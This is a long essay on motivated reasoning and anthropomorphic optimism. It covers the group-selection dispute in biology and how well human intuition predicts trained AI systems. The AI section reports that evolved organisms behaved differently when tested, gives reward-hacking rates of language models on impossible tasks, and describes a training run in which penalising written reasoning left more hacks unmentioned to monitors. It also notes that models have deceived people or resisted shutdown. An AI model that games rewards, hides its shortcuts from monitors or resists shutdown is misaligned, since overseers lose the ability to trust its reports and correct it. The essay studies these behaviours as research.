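According to Smith and colleagues, the dominant view in psychology and economics is that self-deception protects people from threatening information. Supporters of Trivers object that feeling good does not by itself help anyone survive or have children. They also cite a two-year study of almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys, described in Scientific American. Boys who were overconfident about their athletic ability became more popular, but their mental health and performance did not improve. This is modest support for the Trivers view, because overconfidence about intelligence did not have the same social benefit.

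The psychologist Hugo Mercier doubts that overconfidence is beneficial in the long run, and rejects the idea that one part of a person deliberately fools another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* explains why that idea is puzzling. A deceiver ordinarily knows the truth and intends to hide it, so someone who did this to themselves would have to believe and disbelieve the same thing. Yudkowsky's diagnosis doesn't depend on this idea, because a person who thinks mainly of arguments for one side will end up with a slanted view without intending to deceive anyone.

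Spamann favours coherence-based reasoning, an explanation that does not depend on wishes. People want the evidence to fit together, so once they lean towards a conclusion, they reinterpret each piece until it supports that conclusion. The law students had finished arguing when they made their predictions, and no longer had a reason to favour their side. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, report a similar bias in people who investigated a university cheating case for either the student or the university, even though they were instructed to be fair and objective. These findings don't rule out motives, because a wish could affect how people first read the evidence and leave a belief that outlasts the wish.

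Scott Alexander makes a more speculative proposal in the Astral Codex Ten post *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning means repeating what turned out better than expected and avoiding what turned out worse. It works well for plans, since someone mauled by lions should stop going where lions live. It would be disastrous for vision, because seeing a lion is unpleasant and the brain would learn not to see lions. Alexander therefore suggests that the visual parts of the brain don't learn this way, but that newer tasks, such as doing taxes or thinking about politics, may rely partly on brain systems that do. A person who feels dread on opening a budgeting program would then learn not to open it, and a person who dislikes evidence against their political views would learn not to look for it.

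In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, several readers objected that a brain that learned from total reward would still learn to see lions, because being eaten is far worse than being frightened. On this view, lions differ from taxes in how quickly a mistake has consequences. Alexander replied with the example of someone who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but never sells. The only feedback is a pleasant green arrow or an unpleasant red one, yet the person never starts seeing red arrows as green.

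One reader, who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, suggested that thoughts compete for attention according to

$$\text{salience} = P(\text{right}) \times V(\text{if right})$$

where $V$ is how good things would be if the thought were right. On abstract questions people get little feedback about the first term, so the second dominates. This would apply to forecasts about an AI that nobody has built. It also resembles the formula from the experiments on the invented hobby, which multiplied how common an amount was by how good it was.

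Alexander sees his proposal as compatible with Trivers's theory, which explains why a bias would be useful but not how the brain produces it. Humans have only about 20,000 genes, most of which do basic jobs in cells, so he doubts that evolution could easily have encoded a detailed instruction to slant arguments. A side effect of an existing learning system would need much less genetic change.

The two accounts suggest different things about when bias should appear. If its purpose is persuasion, it should get stronger when people expect to persuade someone, as it did in the intelligence-test experiments. If it comes from how thoughts feel, it should also appear when there is nobody to persuade, as Gesiarz and colleagues found in their factory game. This result does not refute Trivers, because an evolved habit might also operate without an audience, but it does show that people can be biased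 without trying to persuade anyone at the time.

### If the evolutionary account is wrong

Most of Yudkowsky's diagnosis does not depend on the Uglak example. The gem-studded laptop is a poor way to provide laptops whether the buyer's reasoning came from ancient politics, a wish for comfort or a quirk of how brains learn. The coincidence argument only requires that the original reason for the choice had little to do with the objective. Whether an argument can persuade a paperclip maximiser depends on how the AI makes decisions, not on human evolution.

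The experimental results would also stand without the evolutionary account. People who have a side tend to judge facts, fairness and other people's decisions in its favour, often within an hour and even when rewarded for accuracy. But there would be less reason to believe in a special instinct for arguing that other people's goals require what we want, or to expect the bias to be stronger in claims about an AI's objective than in other claims that are hard to check.

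The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy. If the bias mainly served persuasion, people might predict more accurately in private, before they had anyone to convince. If it comes from thinking mostly about one side's arguments, privacy would help much less than deliberately looking for the other side's arguments. The experiments somewhat favour the second explanation, because larger prizes and reminders to be neutral had little effect, while listing weaknesses removed most of the gap between plaintiffs and defendants. But that last result comes from a single experiment with 49 pairs, in which people judged a case whose facts they had in front of them.

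## A test case from biology: group selection

Yudkowsky's main real-world example of anthropomorphic optimism is the biologists who expected predators to limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (Yudkowsky, 2007) names Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton among them. Wynne-Edwards, a British ornithologist, published the best-known version of the idea in 1962.

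His argument went roughly as follows, according to the course notes by Sinervo (1997), in *Levels of Selection*. Animals that breed without limit strip their food supply and die out. Groups whose members inherit a tendency to breed less are less likely to go extinct, so they gradually replace the others. Yudkowsky adds that the surviving groups could send migrants to resettle the territory of groups that had crashed. Biologists call this process group selection, because a trait spreads through the success of whole groups even though it puts the individuals that have it at a disadvantage.

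### Why restraint loses inside a group

Suppose all the foxes in a group restrain their breeding, until a mutation produces one that does not. Its cubs eat the rabbits that the other foxes left alone. If restrained foxes each raise two surviving cubs and unrestrained ones raise three, unrestrained foxes will grow from 1% of the group to a majority in twelve generations. The whole group may later starve, but by then few restrained foxes are left.

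The biologist George Williams and others raised this objection in the 1960s. Sinervo's notes add a second objection, that individuals reproduce much faster than groups die out, so a cheating strategy usually has time to spread before extinction can remove the groups it has ruined. A restrained group is also at risk from any unrestrained migrant.

Several readers of Yudkowsky's post protested that animals do limit their breeding. Rabbits under stress reabsorb their fetuses, and elephants and lions have few young at a time. But an animal can leave more descendants by having fewer offspring and looking after them better. Suppose a bird can lay either eight small eggs, each with a 20% chance of producing a surviving chick, or four large ones, each with a 50% chance. The small eggs produce 1.6 survivors on average and the large ones 2, so individual selection alone favours the smaller clutch.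 Yudkowsky says Williams showed that apparent cases of restraint closely matched what was best for the individual. Evidence for Wynne-Edwards's theory would have to show an animal breeding less than is best for its own reproductive success, which is much harder to establish than an animal breeding less than it physically could.

### How closely related the neighbours must be

Group selection can still favour restraint if its benefits go mainly to other restrained animals. Yudkowsky gives the condition as

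$$\frac{C}{B} < F_{ST}$$

where $C$ is what an animal loses by showing restraint, $B$ is what its neighbours gain, and $F_{ST}$ is the average relatedness between a randomly chosen animal and a randomly chosen neighbour. A "neighbour" is any other animal that benefits from the restraint.

A simplified case shows where this comes from. Suppose a proportion $p$ of all foxes carry a gene for restraint, and each fox has one neighbour whose behaviour affects it. A carrier's neighbour is also a carrier with probability $F_{ST} + (1 - F_{ST})p$. For a non-carrier's neighbour, the probability is $(1 - F_{ST})p$. Carriers therefore gain $F_{ST} \times B$ more than non-carriers from their neighbours on average, but lose $C$ through their own restraint. The gene spreads if $F_{ST} \times B > C$.

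If a fox gives up one cub, and the rabbits it spares let its neighbours raise four more, then $C/B$ is 1/4. Restraint then spreads only if neighbours are more closely related than half-siblings, whose relatedness is 0.25. If $F_{ST}$ is 0.05, carriers gain 0.2 cubs and lose 1, so the gene dies out. For restraint to spread, the neighbours would have to gain more than 20 cubs for each one the fox gives up. That seems unlikely, because rabbits that would have fed one cub will usually feed about one other cub, unless the rabbits have time to breed first.

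The group gains three cubs from this act of restraint whatever the value of $F_{ST}$. Wynne-Edwards could therefore be right about the benefit to the group and still make the wrong prediction.

Goodnight (2005) points out in *Multilevel selection* that relatedness in this kind of rule can be read more generally as the share of variation that lies between groups. Family ties raise that share, but so do other things, such as founding each new group from a few individuals who happen to be alike.

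Yudkowsky also cites a simulation that starts with conditions quite favourable to altruists, meaning animals that give up some of their own fitness to help their group. Altruism lowers an individual's fitness by 3%, and an all-altruist group is twice as fit as an all-selfish one. Each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of the animals that die.

| Conditions | Result |
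|---|---|
| As above | Altruists and selfish animals both persist |
| Groups of 50 | Selfish animals take over completely |
| Altruism costs 6% | Selfish animals take over completely |
| Benefit of altruism halved | Selfish animals take over or form a large majority |

If altruism reduces an individual's fitness by more than 10%, group selection works only in groups of about five. A fox that gives up one cub from a litter of five loses 20% of its offspring. The simulation is only one model, but it shows that Wynne-Edwards's proposal could work only under narrow conditions, even on generous assumptions about the benefit of altruism.

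### What Wade's beetles evolved to do

About a decade after the dispute, the biologist Michael Wade created strong group selection artificially. He kept many separate populations of red flour beetles, and every 37 days he chose which would found the next set (*Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, 1976). In one treatment he chose the populations with the most adults, and in another those with the fewest. A control series had no selection between populations, to show the effect of individual selection alone.

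The selected populations changed within three or four generations, and at times differed in size from the controls by more than 200%. The controls also shrank, from an average of over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds, or less than a year. Wade attributed this decline to individual selection. A beetle that eats other beetles' eggs gets a meal and removes competitors for its own young, so selection within a population may well favour behaviour that makes the population smaller.

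In Yudkowsky's retelling, which is only partly right, the beetles selected for low numbers evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. He calls this "massively obvious in retrospect" and uses it to show what the early biologists had missed.

Wade measured nine traits that could affect population size. As a group, the populations selected for low numbers were no worse than the controls on the traits that would help numbers grow. Their adults ate eggs and larvae at lower average rates than the control adults did, and at about the same rates as adults from populations selected for high numbers. Yet these populations remained much smaller than the controls, which surprised Wade until he looked at each population separately. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, and others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. He concluded that the populations had responded differently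 because there are many ways for a population to stay small.

The detail about female larvae seems to have no basis in the paper. If some populations had evolved to eat mainly females, the proportion of females among the survivors should have varied between populations, and Wade apparently found no evidence that it did. Yudkowsky may have misread the results, or assumed that eating females would be the most efficient way to limit growth. A reader commented under the original post that his report of the study was not completely accurate, but the claim remains in the edited version of the essay.

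The correction weakens the story because some populations did lay fewer eggs, which is the closest a beetle can come to the restraint Wynne-Edwards expected. Cannibalism and slow growth appeared as well. This doesn't show that he was right about nature, because Wade imposed the selection himself by removing the larger populations every 37 days. We also don't know whether the beetles that laid fewer eggs were sacrificing anything for their group, since Wade selected populations for being small, whatever the cause. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that selection for small populations would produce cannibalism *instead of* restraint.

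The response a population evolved depended on the inherited differences it happened to contain, and beetles do have such differences. *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior* (Giray, Luyten and colleagues, 2001) describes laboratory strains of a related species that kept distinct rates of cannibalism for over twenty years with no selection to maintain them. As with Deep Blue, it was easier to predict the result, small populations, than how any one population would reach it.

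### Hens selected by the cage

Group selection in hens gave a result that most people would find much more pleasing. Hens that share a cage often peck one another, sometimes fatally. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment, begun in 1982, in which each cage held the offspring of one father. Muir kept or rejected each family as a whole according to how the group performed. Yearly mortality in these cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth.

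The number of eggs laid per hen originally placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237, an increase of 160%. Most of the increase came from hens living longer, as average survival roughly doubled from 169 to 348 days. The daily laying rate of living hens rose from 52% to 68%.

In an essay for ProSocial World, the biologist David Sloan Wilson says that Muir also bred from the best layer in each cage, and that after six generations this produced vicious hens that killed one another and laid fewer eggs. Muir's own summary describes a different comparison, between the group-selected hens and unselected hens kept one to a cage. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Craig and Muir (1996) compared the behaviour of the group-selected hens with that of unselected and commercial stocks.

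This difference affects one of Wilson's arguments. Some biologists object that the hens in each cage were relatives, so Muir's result is an example of kin selection, in which a trait spreads because it helps relatives who also carry it. Wilson replies that kinship cannot explain the difference between the two methods, because the hens were siblings in both. That reply works only if the experiment included the second method. Without that method, the objection that kinship helped is reasonable, though kinship and group selection are not necessarily rival explanations. Hens caged with relatives meet the $F_{ST}$ condition far more easily than foxes sharing a valley with strangers.

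Sinervo's notes describe a simpler demonstration of the effect of kinship. David Pfennig raised the larvae of a cannibalistic salamander with full siblings, half-siblings or unrelated larvae. They ate one another most often when unrelated, less often when they were half-siblings, and least often when they were full siblings.

Muir's hens are evidence against the idea that realistic predictions about evolution should be ugly. He selected for eggs and survival, and a hen that kills its cagemates reduces both. Wade selected some of his populations for few adults, and eating the young is one way to achieve that. In the populations he selected for high numbers, nearly every trait he measured changed in a direction that would increase numbers. Both men selected whole groups, and whether the animals became gentler depended mostly on what the groups were selected for.

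### The revival of group selection and its critics

Biologists who defend group selection today usually call it multilevel selection, because they think selection acts on genes, individuals and groups at the same time. *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017) gives the basic argument. Helping one's group takes time and energy and may be risky, which puts the helper at a disadvantage to other members. Even without these drawbacks, helping gives no advantage within the group if everyone shares the benefit. So if such behaviour spreads, it must be because groups with it contribute more to later generations than groups without it.

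This does not revive Wynne-Edwards's original prediction. Goodnight, who supports multilevel selection, calls the attempt to explain self-regulating populations by group selection a dismal failure, but he considers the group-selection explanation of unequal sex ratios in some species a great success. Group selection can also limit the spread of a harmful gene. In Sinervo's example, male mice with one copy of the t-allele pass it to 85–95% of their sperm, while males with two copies are sterile. Calculations that ignored groups predicted that the t-allele would reach a frequency of 70%, but its frequency in wild populations was 36%. Mice live in small groups, usually with two adult males, and a group dies out if both are sterile. Readers of Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether this explanation was needed, since the t-allele may also slightly harm males with one copy.

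The strongest evidence for the revival comes from the laboratory. Goodnight lists a dozen studies, including several by Wade and the one on hens. All of them found a significant response to group selection, and the responses were larger than the older models suggested. Stevens (2000), in *Experimental studies of group selection*, reports that group selection was often as strong as individual selection in both natural and experimental populations.

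One reason Goodnight discusses for these large responses is that Wade founded each new population from a single old one, so differences between populations could build up over generations. Early models assumed instead that members of successful groups mixed before forming new ones, which mostly erased those differences. Wade also found that random extinction followed by recolonisation made populations differ more, so such differences do not depend on an experimenter choosing which populations survive.

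The other reason is that early models usually gave each gene a fixed effect, whereas a real gene's effect can depend on the genes around it. Goodnight tested this by selecting whole communities of two flour beetle species. The communities responded to selection, but the differences disappeared when he separated the species. When he paired a selected species with an unselected partner, the differences in how often beetles left came back, but those in population size did not. Selection had apparently acted on a combination of two species, which individual selection could not have favoured as a unit.

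Wilson complains that this evidence had almost no influence on most evolutionary biologists. He argues that anyone who considers the laboratory conditions artificial should run another experiment under different conditions instead of ignoring the results. That is a fair reply to someone who says group selection can't work, but it is less convincing against Williams's point about speed, because an experimenter who replaces populations every 37 days has removed the delay that Williams thought would defeat group selection in nature.

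In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, Pinker (2012) objects that people use "group selection" to mean several different things. Some mean only that individuals do better when their group does well, which individual selection can explain. He quotes Williams's remark that a fleet herd of deer is really just a herd of fleet deer. Others apply the term to religions and empires, which do not produce many slightly altered copies of themselves that then compete. A third use covers traits that harm an individual but help its group. Pinker thinks selection will remove these traits unless groups produce new groups faster than their members reproduce, which he considers possible in theory but unlikely in practice.

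Part of this disagreement is about how to describe the same events. When a worker bee dies defending its hive, supporters of group selection point to the colony's success. According to Pinker, most biologists point out that the bee has protected copies of its own genes inside the queen. Goodnight explains why both descriptions can work by breaking the standard rule for kin selection into selection against the altruist within its group, selection for groups containing altruists, and how strongly the trait is inherited. Dimond argues in a dissertation on the controversy that it was several connected debates, and that new theory and data changed some of them much more than the disputes about method.

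Yudkowsky accepts more of the revival than his essay's title suggests. He agrees that group structure always exerts some selection pressure, and that ignoring it makes the mathematics wrong. He also accepts that punishing cheats can change the outcome, since restraint may then be better for the individual too. But he rejects the older idea that group selection would routinely produce large sacrifices without punishment, close kinship or some other protection against cheating. He and Goodnight therefore agree about restrained predators.

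### Wishful thinking or a lack of theory

Yudkowsky is confident that the early biologists started from the beautiful idea of nature in harmony, settled on group selection as the reason for it, and stopped looking. He thinks that if they had been trying to make a neutral prediction, they would have thought of cannibalism long before restraint.

He offers little direct evidence for this history. His essay does not quote Wynne-Edwards or the others, so it does not show which idea came first or which alternatives they considered. He says the observation that predators did not restrain their breeding finally settled the dispute, but admits he has forgotten which species it was. His strongest evidence that the biologists had missed something obvious was Wade's experiment, but its results were more varied than he reported.

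The state of biology in 1962 explains a good deal without any wishful thinking. Many animals do have fewer young than they could, and it took careful work to show that this was usually best for the individual. Biologists often spoke of behaviour as good for the species, so one could have picked up the assumption from colleagues. Hamilton did not publish his rule comparing what an altruist loses with what its relatives gain until 1964. The economist Barkley Rosser, who edited a journal issue on multilevel selection, commented under Yudkowsky's post that Wynne-Edwards had not known the conditions under which group selection works.

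But anyone who understood natural selection could have raised the main objection without an equation, by asking what would happen to one unrestrained fox in a restrained group. Boom-and-bust cycles in animals such as lynx and hares were also well known by then, and should have made it harder to believe that predators generally protect their food supply. Wynne-Edwards's supporters knew enough to see the problem, even if they could not yet have calculated how serious it was.

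Wishful thinking and ignorance should have led biologists to propose different kinds of behaviour. Biologists who simply failed to think about cheats should have been equally ready to propose unpleasant behaviour that helped the group, such as killing weak members in a famine. Biologists who wanted nature to be harmonious should mostly have proposed gentle behaviour. Yudkowsky's impression, which he doesn't support with a count, is that amateurs who invoke group selection always propose an altruistic sacrifice with a beautiful result, and never cannibalism. Finding the same pattern in the scientific literature before 1966 would be good evidence for his diagnosis.

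The evidence so far suggests that the lack of a clear theory explains the central mistake better than the idea's appeal does. Wynne-Edwards asked whether restraint would help a group survive, but he also needed to ask whether restrained animals would leave more descendants than unrestrained ones living beside them. A person could make that mistake about a trait they found horrible. The idea's appeal may still explain why people chose this trait and were satisfied with the argument for it. Williams's criticism worked whether or not that appeal had influenced anyone, because it supplied the missing comparison, and restraint failed it.

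## How well human intuition predicts trained AI systems

Someone forecasting a trained AI may be predicting either the training process or the finished model. Training is an optimiser that repeatedly adjusts a model in whatever direction improves its score on some measure, such as how many tests a program passes. The finished model may pursue that measure, some other objective, or nothing that a single objective describes well. Human intuition could therefore be bad at predicting what training will produce and still be fairly good at predicting what the model will do.

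### Surprises from simulated evolution

Some of the oldest evidence about training comes from researchers who run evolution inside a computer. Their programs copy digital organisms with random changes, score each one by a formula the researcher wrote, and breed from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from this field. In one, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could travel across the ground, so he scored them by their speed. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and turned their height into speed by falling over, some with a somersault, instead of learning to walk or slither.

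Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself too quickly. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the inputs that marked the test, so they passed it and copied quickly everywhere else. When Ofria made the test inputs look like the ordinary ones, the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, and enough of them passed the test.

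Sims expected walking, which would have raised the score in his experiment, but falling over scored higher. His expectation passed only the easy check of whether a policy serves the objective. These programs had also learned nothing from people, which makes them more like natural selection than like a current language model.

The collection can't be used to estimate how often such surprises happen, because Lehman and colleagues picked 32 stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits", and nobody submitted experiments in which evolution did what the researcher expected. Some of the surprises were also welcome, because evolution found better solutions than the researcher had thought possible. The collection includes a fair warning that, in hindsight, it is hard to believe you wouldn't have thought of the falling creatures yourself.

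### Shortcuts taken by language models

Developers now measure reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training or test measure in a way its designers did not intend. One method is to give a model tasks that have no honest solution, so that any "success" must be a hack. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, gives these rates for two of its 2026 models:

| Impossible tasks | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
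|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer screen | No warning | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer screen | Told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

A forecaster who imagined the model as a conscientious employee would expect it to report that the task was impossible, especially after a warning. For Mythos Preview, that forecast was right 80% of the time on the coding tasks and 96% on the others. The forecast was less accurate for Opus 4.6, which hacked the screen tasks more often after the warning, although a gap of that size could be chance if there were few tasks. These figures don't measure how often the models hack ordinary tasks, where honest work can succeed.

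A newer model surprised its testers in a different way. HeadTopics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動*, a Japanese news report, describes a test by Goodhart Labs in which Claude Fable 5.2 had to solve hard mathematics problems "in its head". The tool for entering answers could also work as a calculator, but Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated with it. However, the model stopped within three minutes in 12 of the 17 runs where the calculator was available, compared with 6 of the 19 where it wasn't. Without the calculator it also worked for longer and got more answers right. Goodhart Labs thinks the model was saving effort, not hiding its ability. Anyone who imagined a student tempted to cheat would probably have predicted that the model would either use the calculator or ignore it, not that it would stop sooner when the calculator was available.

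Reward hacking can also change form when developers try to discourage it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main ones in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while the features of solutions that usually accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

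If the 26% rise means 26% more hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks with some mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. This was a small run that Google did not use for any product.

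Developers who penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning hope that it will stop taking them. But the model can also avoid the penalty, and keep the reward, by taking shortcuts without mentioning them. A human analogy would have predicted this, because a manager who punishes staff for admitting to shortcuts soon hears fewer admissions. So comparing an AI to a person can work when the person is not admirable. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's policy of not using its monitors' findings as a training signal, which Google adopted to keep the reasoning useful for spotting misbehaviour.

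### Predicting what an AI can do

People can be wrong about an AI's ability or about its choices, and the two kinds of error need different evidence. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied beliefs about ability in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. Their term "human generalization function" describes how people use a model's answer to one question to judge whether it will get another right. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

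For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. When they did, BERT, a small language model, could predict their revisions fairly well. It predicted that people are more likely to revise after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). People's generalisations could be badly wrong. For example, participants who saw Llama-2 70B correctly track which positions some footballers had swapped became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

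Vafa and colleagues then asked whether better models are easier to judge. Let $y$ be 1 if a model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ be a person's confidence, from 0 to 1, that it will. They scored each judgement as

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

and scaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. Here $\alpha$ is how much a wrong answer matters. With $\alpha$ at 1, a person should use the model whenever they are more than 50% confident in it. With $\alpha$ at 99, they should require 99%.

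At the 50% level, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models (0.569) and the small model Alpaca the worst (0.466). At 99%, GPT-4 had the worst score (0.379) and Alpaca the best (0.392). Nearly all of the score at that level comes from questions the model got wrong, so both figures mean that people were, on average, a little over 60% confident in the model's wrong answers. The reversal is tiny, and the study used BERT's estimates in place of real people's beliefs. The result is better evidence that people trust wrong answers too much than that stronger models mislead them more.

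Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make these mistakes because they expect problems that are hard for humans to be hard for AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the people 67%, but how hard a problem was for people had no relation to whether ChatGPT solved it. Other participants then predicted the results. Their confidence in a correct answer fell as problems got harder for humans, about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for another person (slopes of −0.32 and −0.65). They apparently realised that ChatGPT was different from people but underestimated how different. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

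Experience helped only partly. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants decide 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and showed them the result each time. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best plan was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and a human-like style, 55% of participants ended up with this plan, and 34% gave everything to the AI. When it was presented as a neutral "black box", 73% ended up with the best plan and 15% gave everything to the AI. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

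Dreyfuss and Raux found the same habit outside mathematics in a field experiment with 905 current or expecting parents, who were shown useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Half the parents saw mistakes a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which one to buy. The other half saw equally useless answers that no person would give. In the first group, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over links to articles, compared with 39% in the second, even though most of the chatbot's answers to users were very helpful.

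*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they don't.

These are mistakes about what an AI can do rather than what it wants, but they can still support a pleasing forecast. Many arguments for peaceful trade with an AI depend on its still needing human workers, and someone who sees a model fail at a task a child could do may conclude that it will need people for a long time. Judging an AI by what humans find difficult can also make people overestimate it, as happened to the participants who gave it every problem. The models in these experiments are several generations old, and current ones would solve far more of the problems, so this habit is likely to outlast the particular numbers.

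### Predicting what an AI will choose

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested whether people expect an AI to choose as humans do. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine economic decisions for small amounts of money. They then predicted the average choice of an AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, that had to decide on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10%. They could read the exact instructions the AI had received.

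| Decision | What people chose | What people predicted for GPT-4o | What GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the recipient gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Number chosen when the aim is to guess two-thirds of the average | 51 | 49 | 24 |

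In the prisoner's dilemma, both players did better if both cooperated than if neither did, but each could gain more by not cooperating.

In every decision, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues describe this with a simple formula. If $\bar{X}$ is the average human choice, $\bar{Y}$ the AI's choice and $\bar{P}$ the average prediction, then

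$$\bar{P} = \bar{X} + r\,(\bar{Y} - \bar{X})$$

An $r$ of 1 means people predicted the AI perfectly, and 0 means they predicted what a human would do. The estimates of $r$ ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. These slightly overstate people's accuracy because the measure ignores direction. In the betting task, people expected GPT-4o to bet more than humans did, but it bet far less.

People's predictions also leaned towards their own choices. Compared with other participants, people who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 tokens more. Generous people also predicted a generous AI in a giving task they had not done themselves, so they were not just repeating an earlier answer. People who used AI often were no more accurate.

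The errors look more like projection than optimism, so the experiment supports the "anthropomorphic" part of Yudkowsky's term better than the "optimism" part, at least for small sums and an AI that nobody feared. People expected GPT-4o to cooperate much more than it did, which fits a rosy view of AI, but they also expected it to give away much less than it did. Someone who only wanted to believe that AI is kind would have overestimated both. However, some people may not have wanted GPT-4o to be generous, since it was giving away its user's tokens.

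In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the study with 300 new participants, who predicted *other people's* choices instead. They projected their own preferences about as much as the first group had, but predicted much more accurately. For example, they guessed that 56% of people would cooperate, and 55% did. Projecting your own preferences works when the other party resembles you, but GPT-4o did not resemble the participants enough.

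This finding bears on the dispute about human training data, because GPT-4o had learned from an enormous amount of human writing and still chose very differently from people. However, the researchers had the model answer immediately, with no written reasoning, and a model that reasons first might choose differently. They also accept that newer models may come closer to what people expect, but they think people will still project their own preferences, since those with different tastes will keep making different guesses about the same AI.

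### The argument from human training data

The best reason to trust human intuition about language models is that they learn from human text. A model that learns to predict what people write has to represent a great deal of what people mean and want. A person's guess about such a model may therefore be better informed than a biologist's guess about how natural selection would shape foxes, since natural selection does not learn from human text.

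Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects to using evolution as a guide to AI training. Yudkowsky often points out that evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet they ended up loving ice cream, which did not exist when their tastes evolved. Pope replies that this isn't mysterious. Evolution shaped the brain's reward circuits, and when people ate ice cream, the circuits responded and people learned to seek more of it. He thinks AI training resembles this learning within a lifetime. Developers choose what to reward during training, so he concludes that they should not reward an AI for bad actions, though he doesn't say that this is easy.

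Critics answer that Pope's advice amounts to "use the right reward", which is exactly what developers don't know how to do. Suppose $f$ is the objective they want and $g$ is another objective that agrees with it on every training example:

$$f(x) = g(x) \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in training, but } f(x') \neq g(x') \ \text{ for some new } x'$$

Training alone can't distinguish the two, and ice cream is the new case in which they differ. The accidental penalty at Google also shows that developers sometimes reward or punish something they did not mean to. But Pope's objection still matters. Even if Yudkowsky is entirely right about the group selection dispute, it would only show how people reason about a process with no human data and no supervisor, so it would not establish how often they will be wrong about one that has both.

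In an essay about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that evolution could not have given early humans the goal of maximising inclusive genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. A language model, however, learns what "honesty", "harmlessness" and "helpfulness" mean early in its training, before developers start to shape its behaviour. Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand these concepts without caring about them, but he thinks learning them so early makes its motives more likely to be built from them. He also notes that researchers often find recognisable concepts inside models, though they are more likely to notice and report these than incomprehensible ones.

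Carlsmith complains that pessimists treat a model's strange behaviour in a new situation as a sign of danger, but don't treat good behaviour in one as a sign of safety, even though it is far more common. The digital evolution stories have the same problem, because nobody recorded the successes. Reward hacking rates on impossible tasks are also a poor measure of how well intuition does overall, because they leave out ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe, where the model usually does what the person expects.

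Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of the safety-related behaviour in Google's Gemini models comes from learning to predict text and then supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever scores well, contributed much less. If so, Gemini's good behaviour owes more to imitation than to the kind of optimisation that made Sims's creatures fall over. Google DeepMind does not extend the finding to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. The result surprised the company's own researchers, so even people who study a model for a living can misjudge what training did to it.

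The bad behaviour researchers have seen so far is also fairly easy to understand. According to Carlsmith, when models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly do it to finish a task, be helpful or protect a value they learned, or because they have slipped into a recognisable character. Some may have come to value survival or power for its own sake, but that is a familiar motive too. He knows of no especially worrying case in which a model went rogue for a truly strange long-term goal, though he says this could change quickly.

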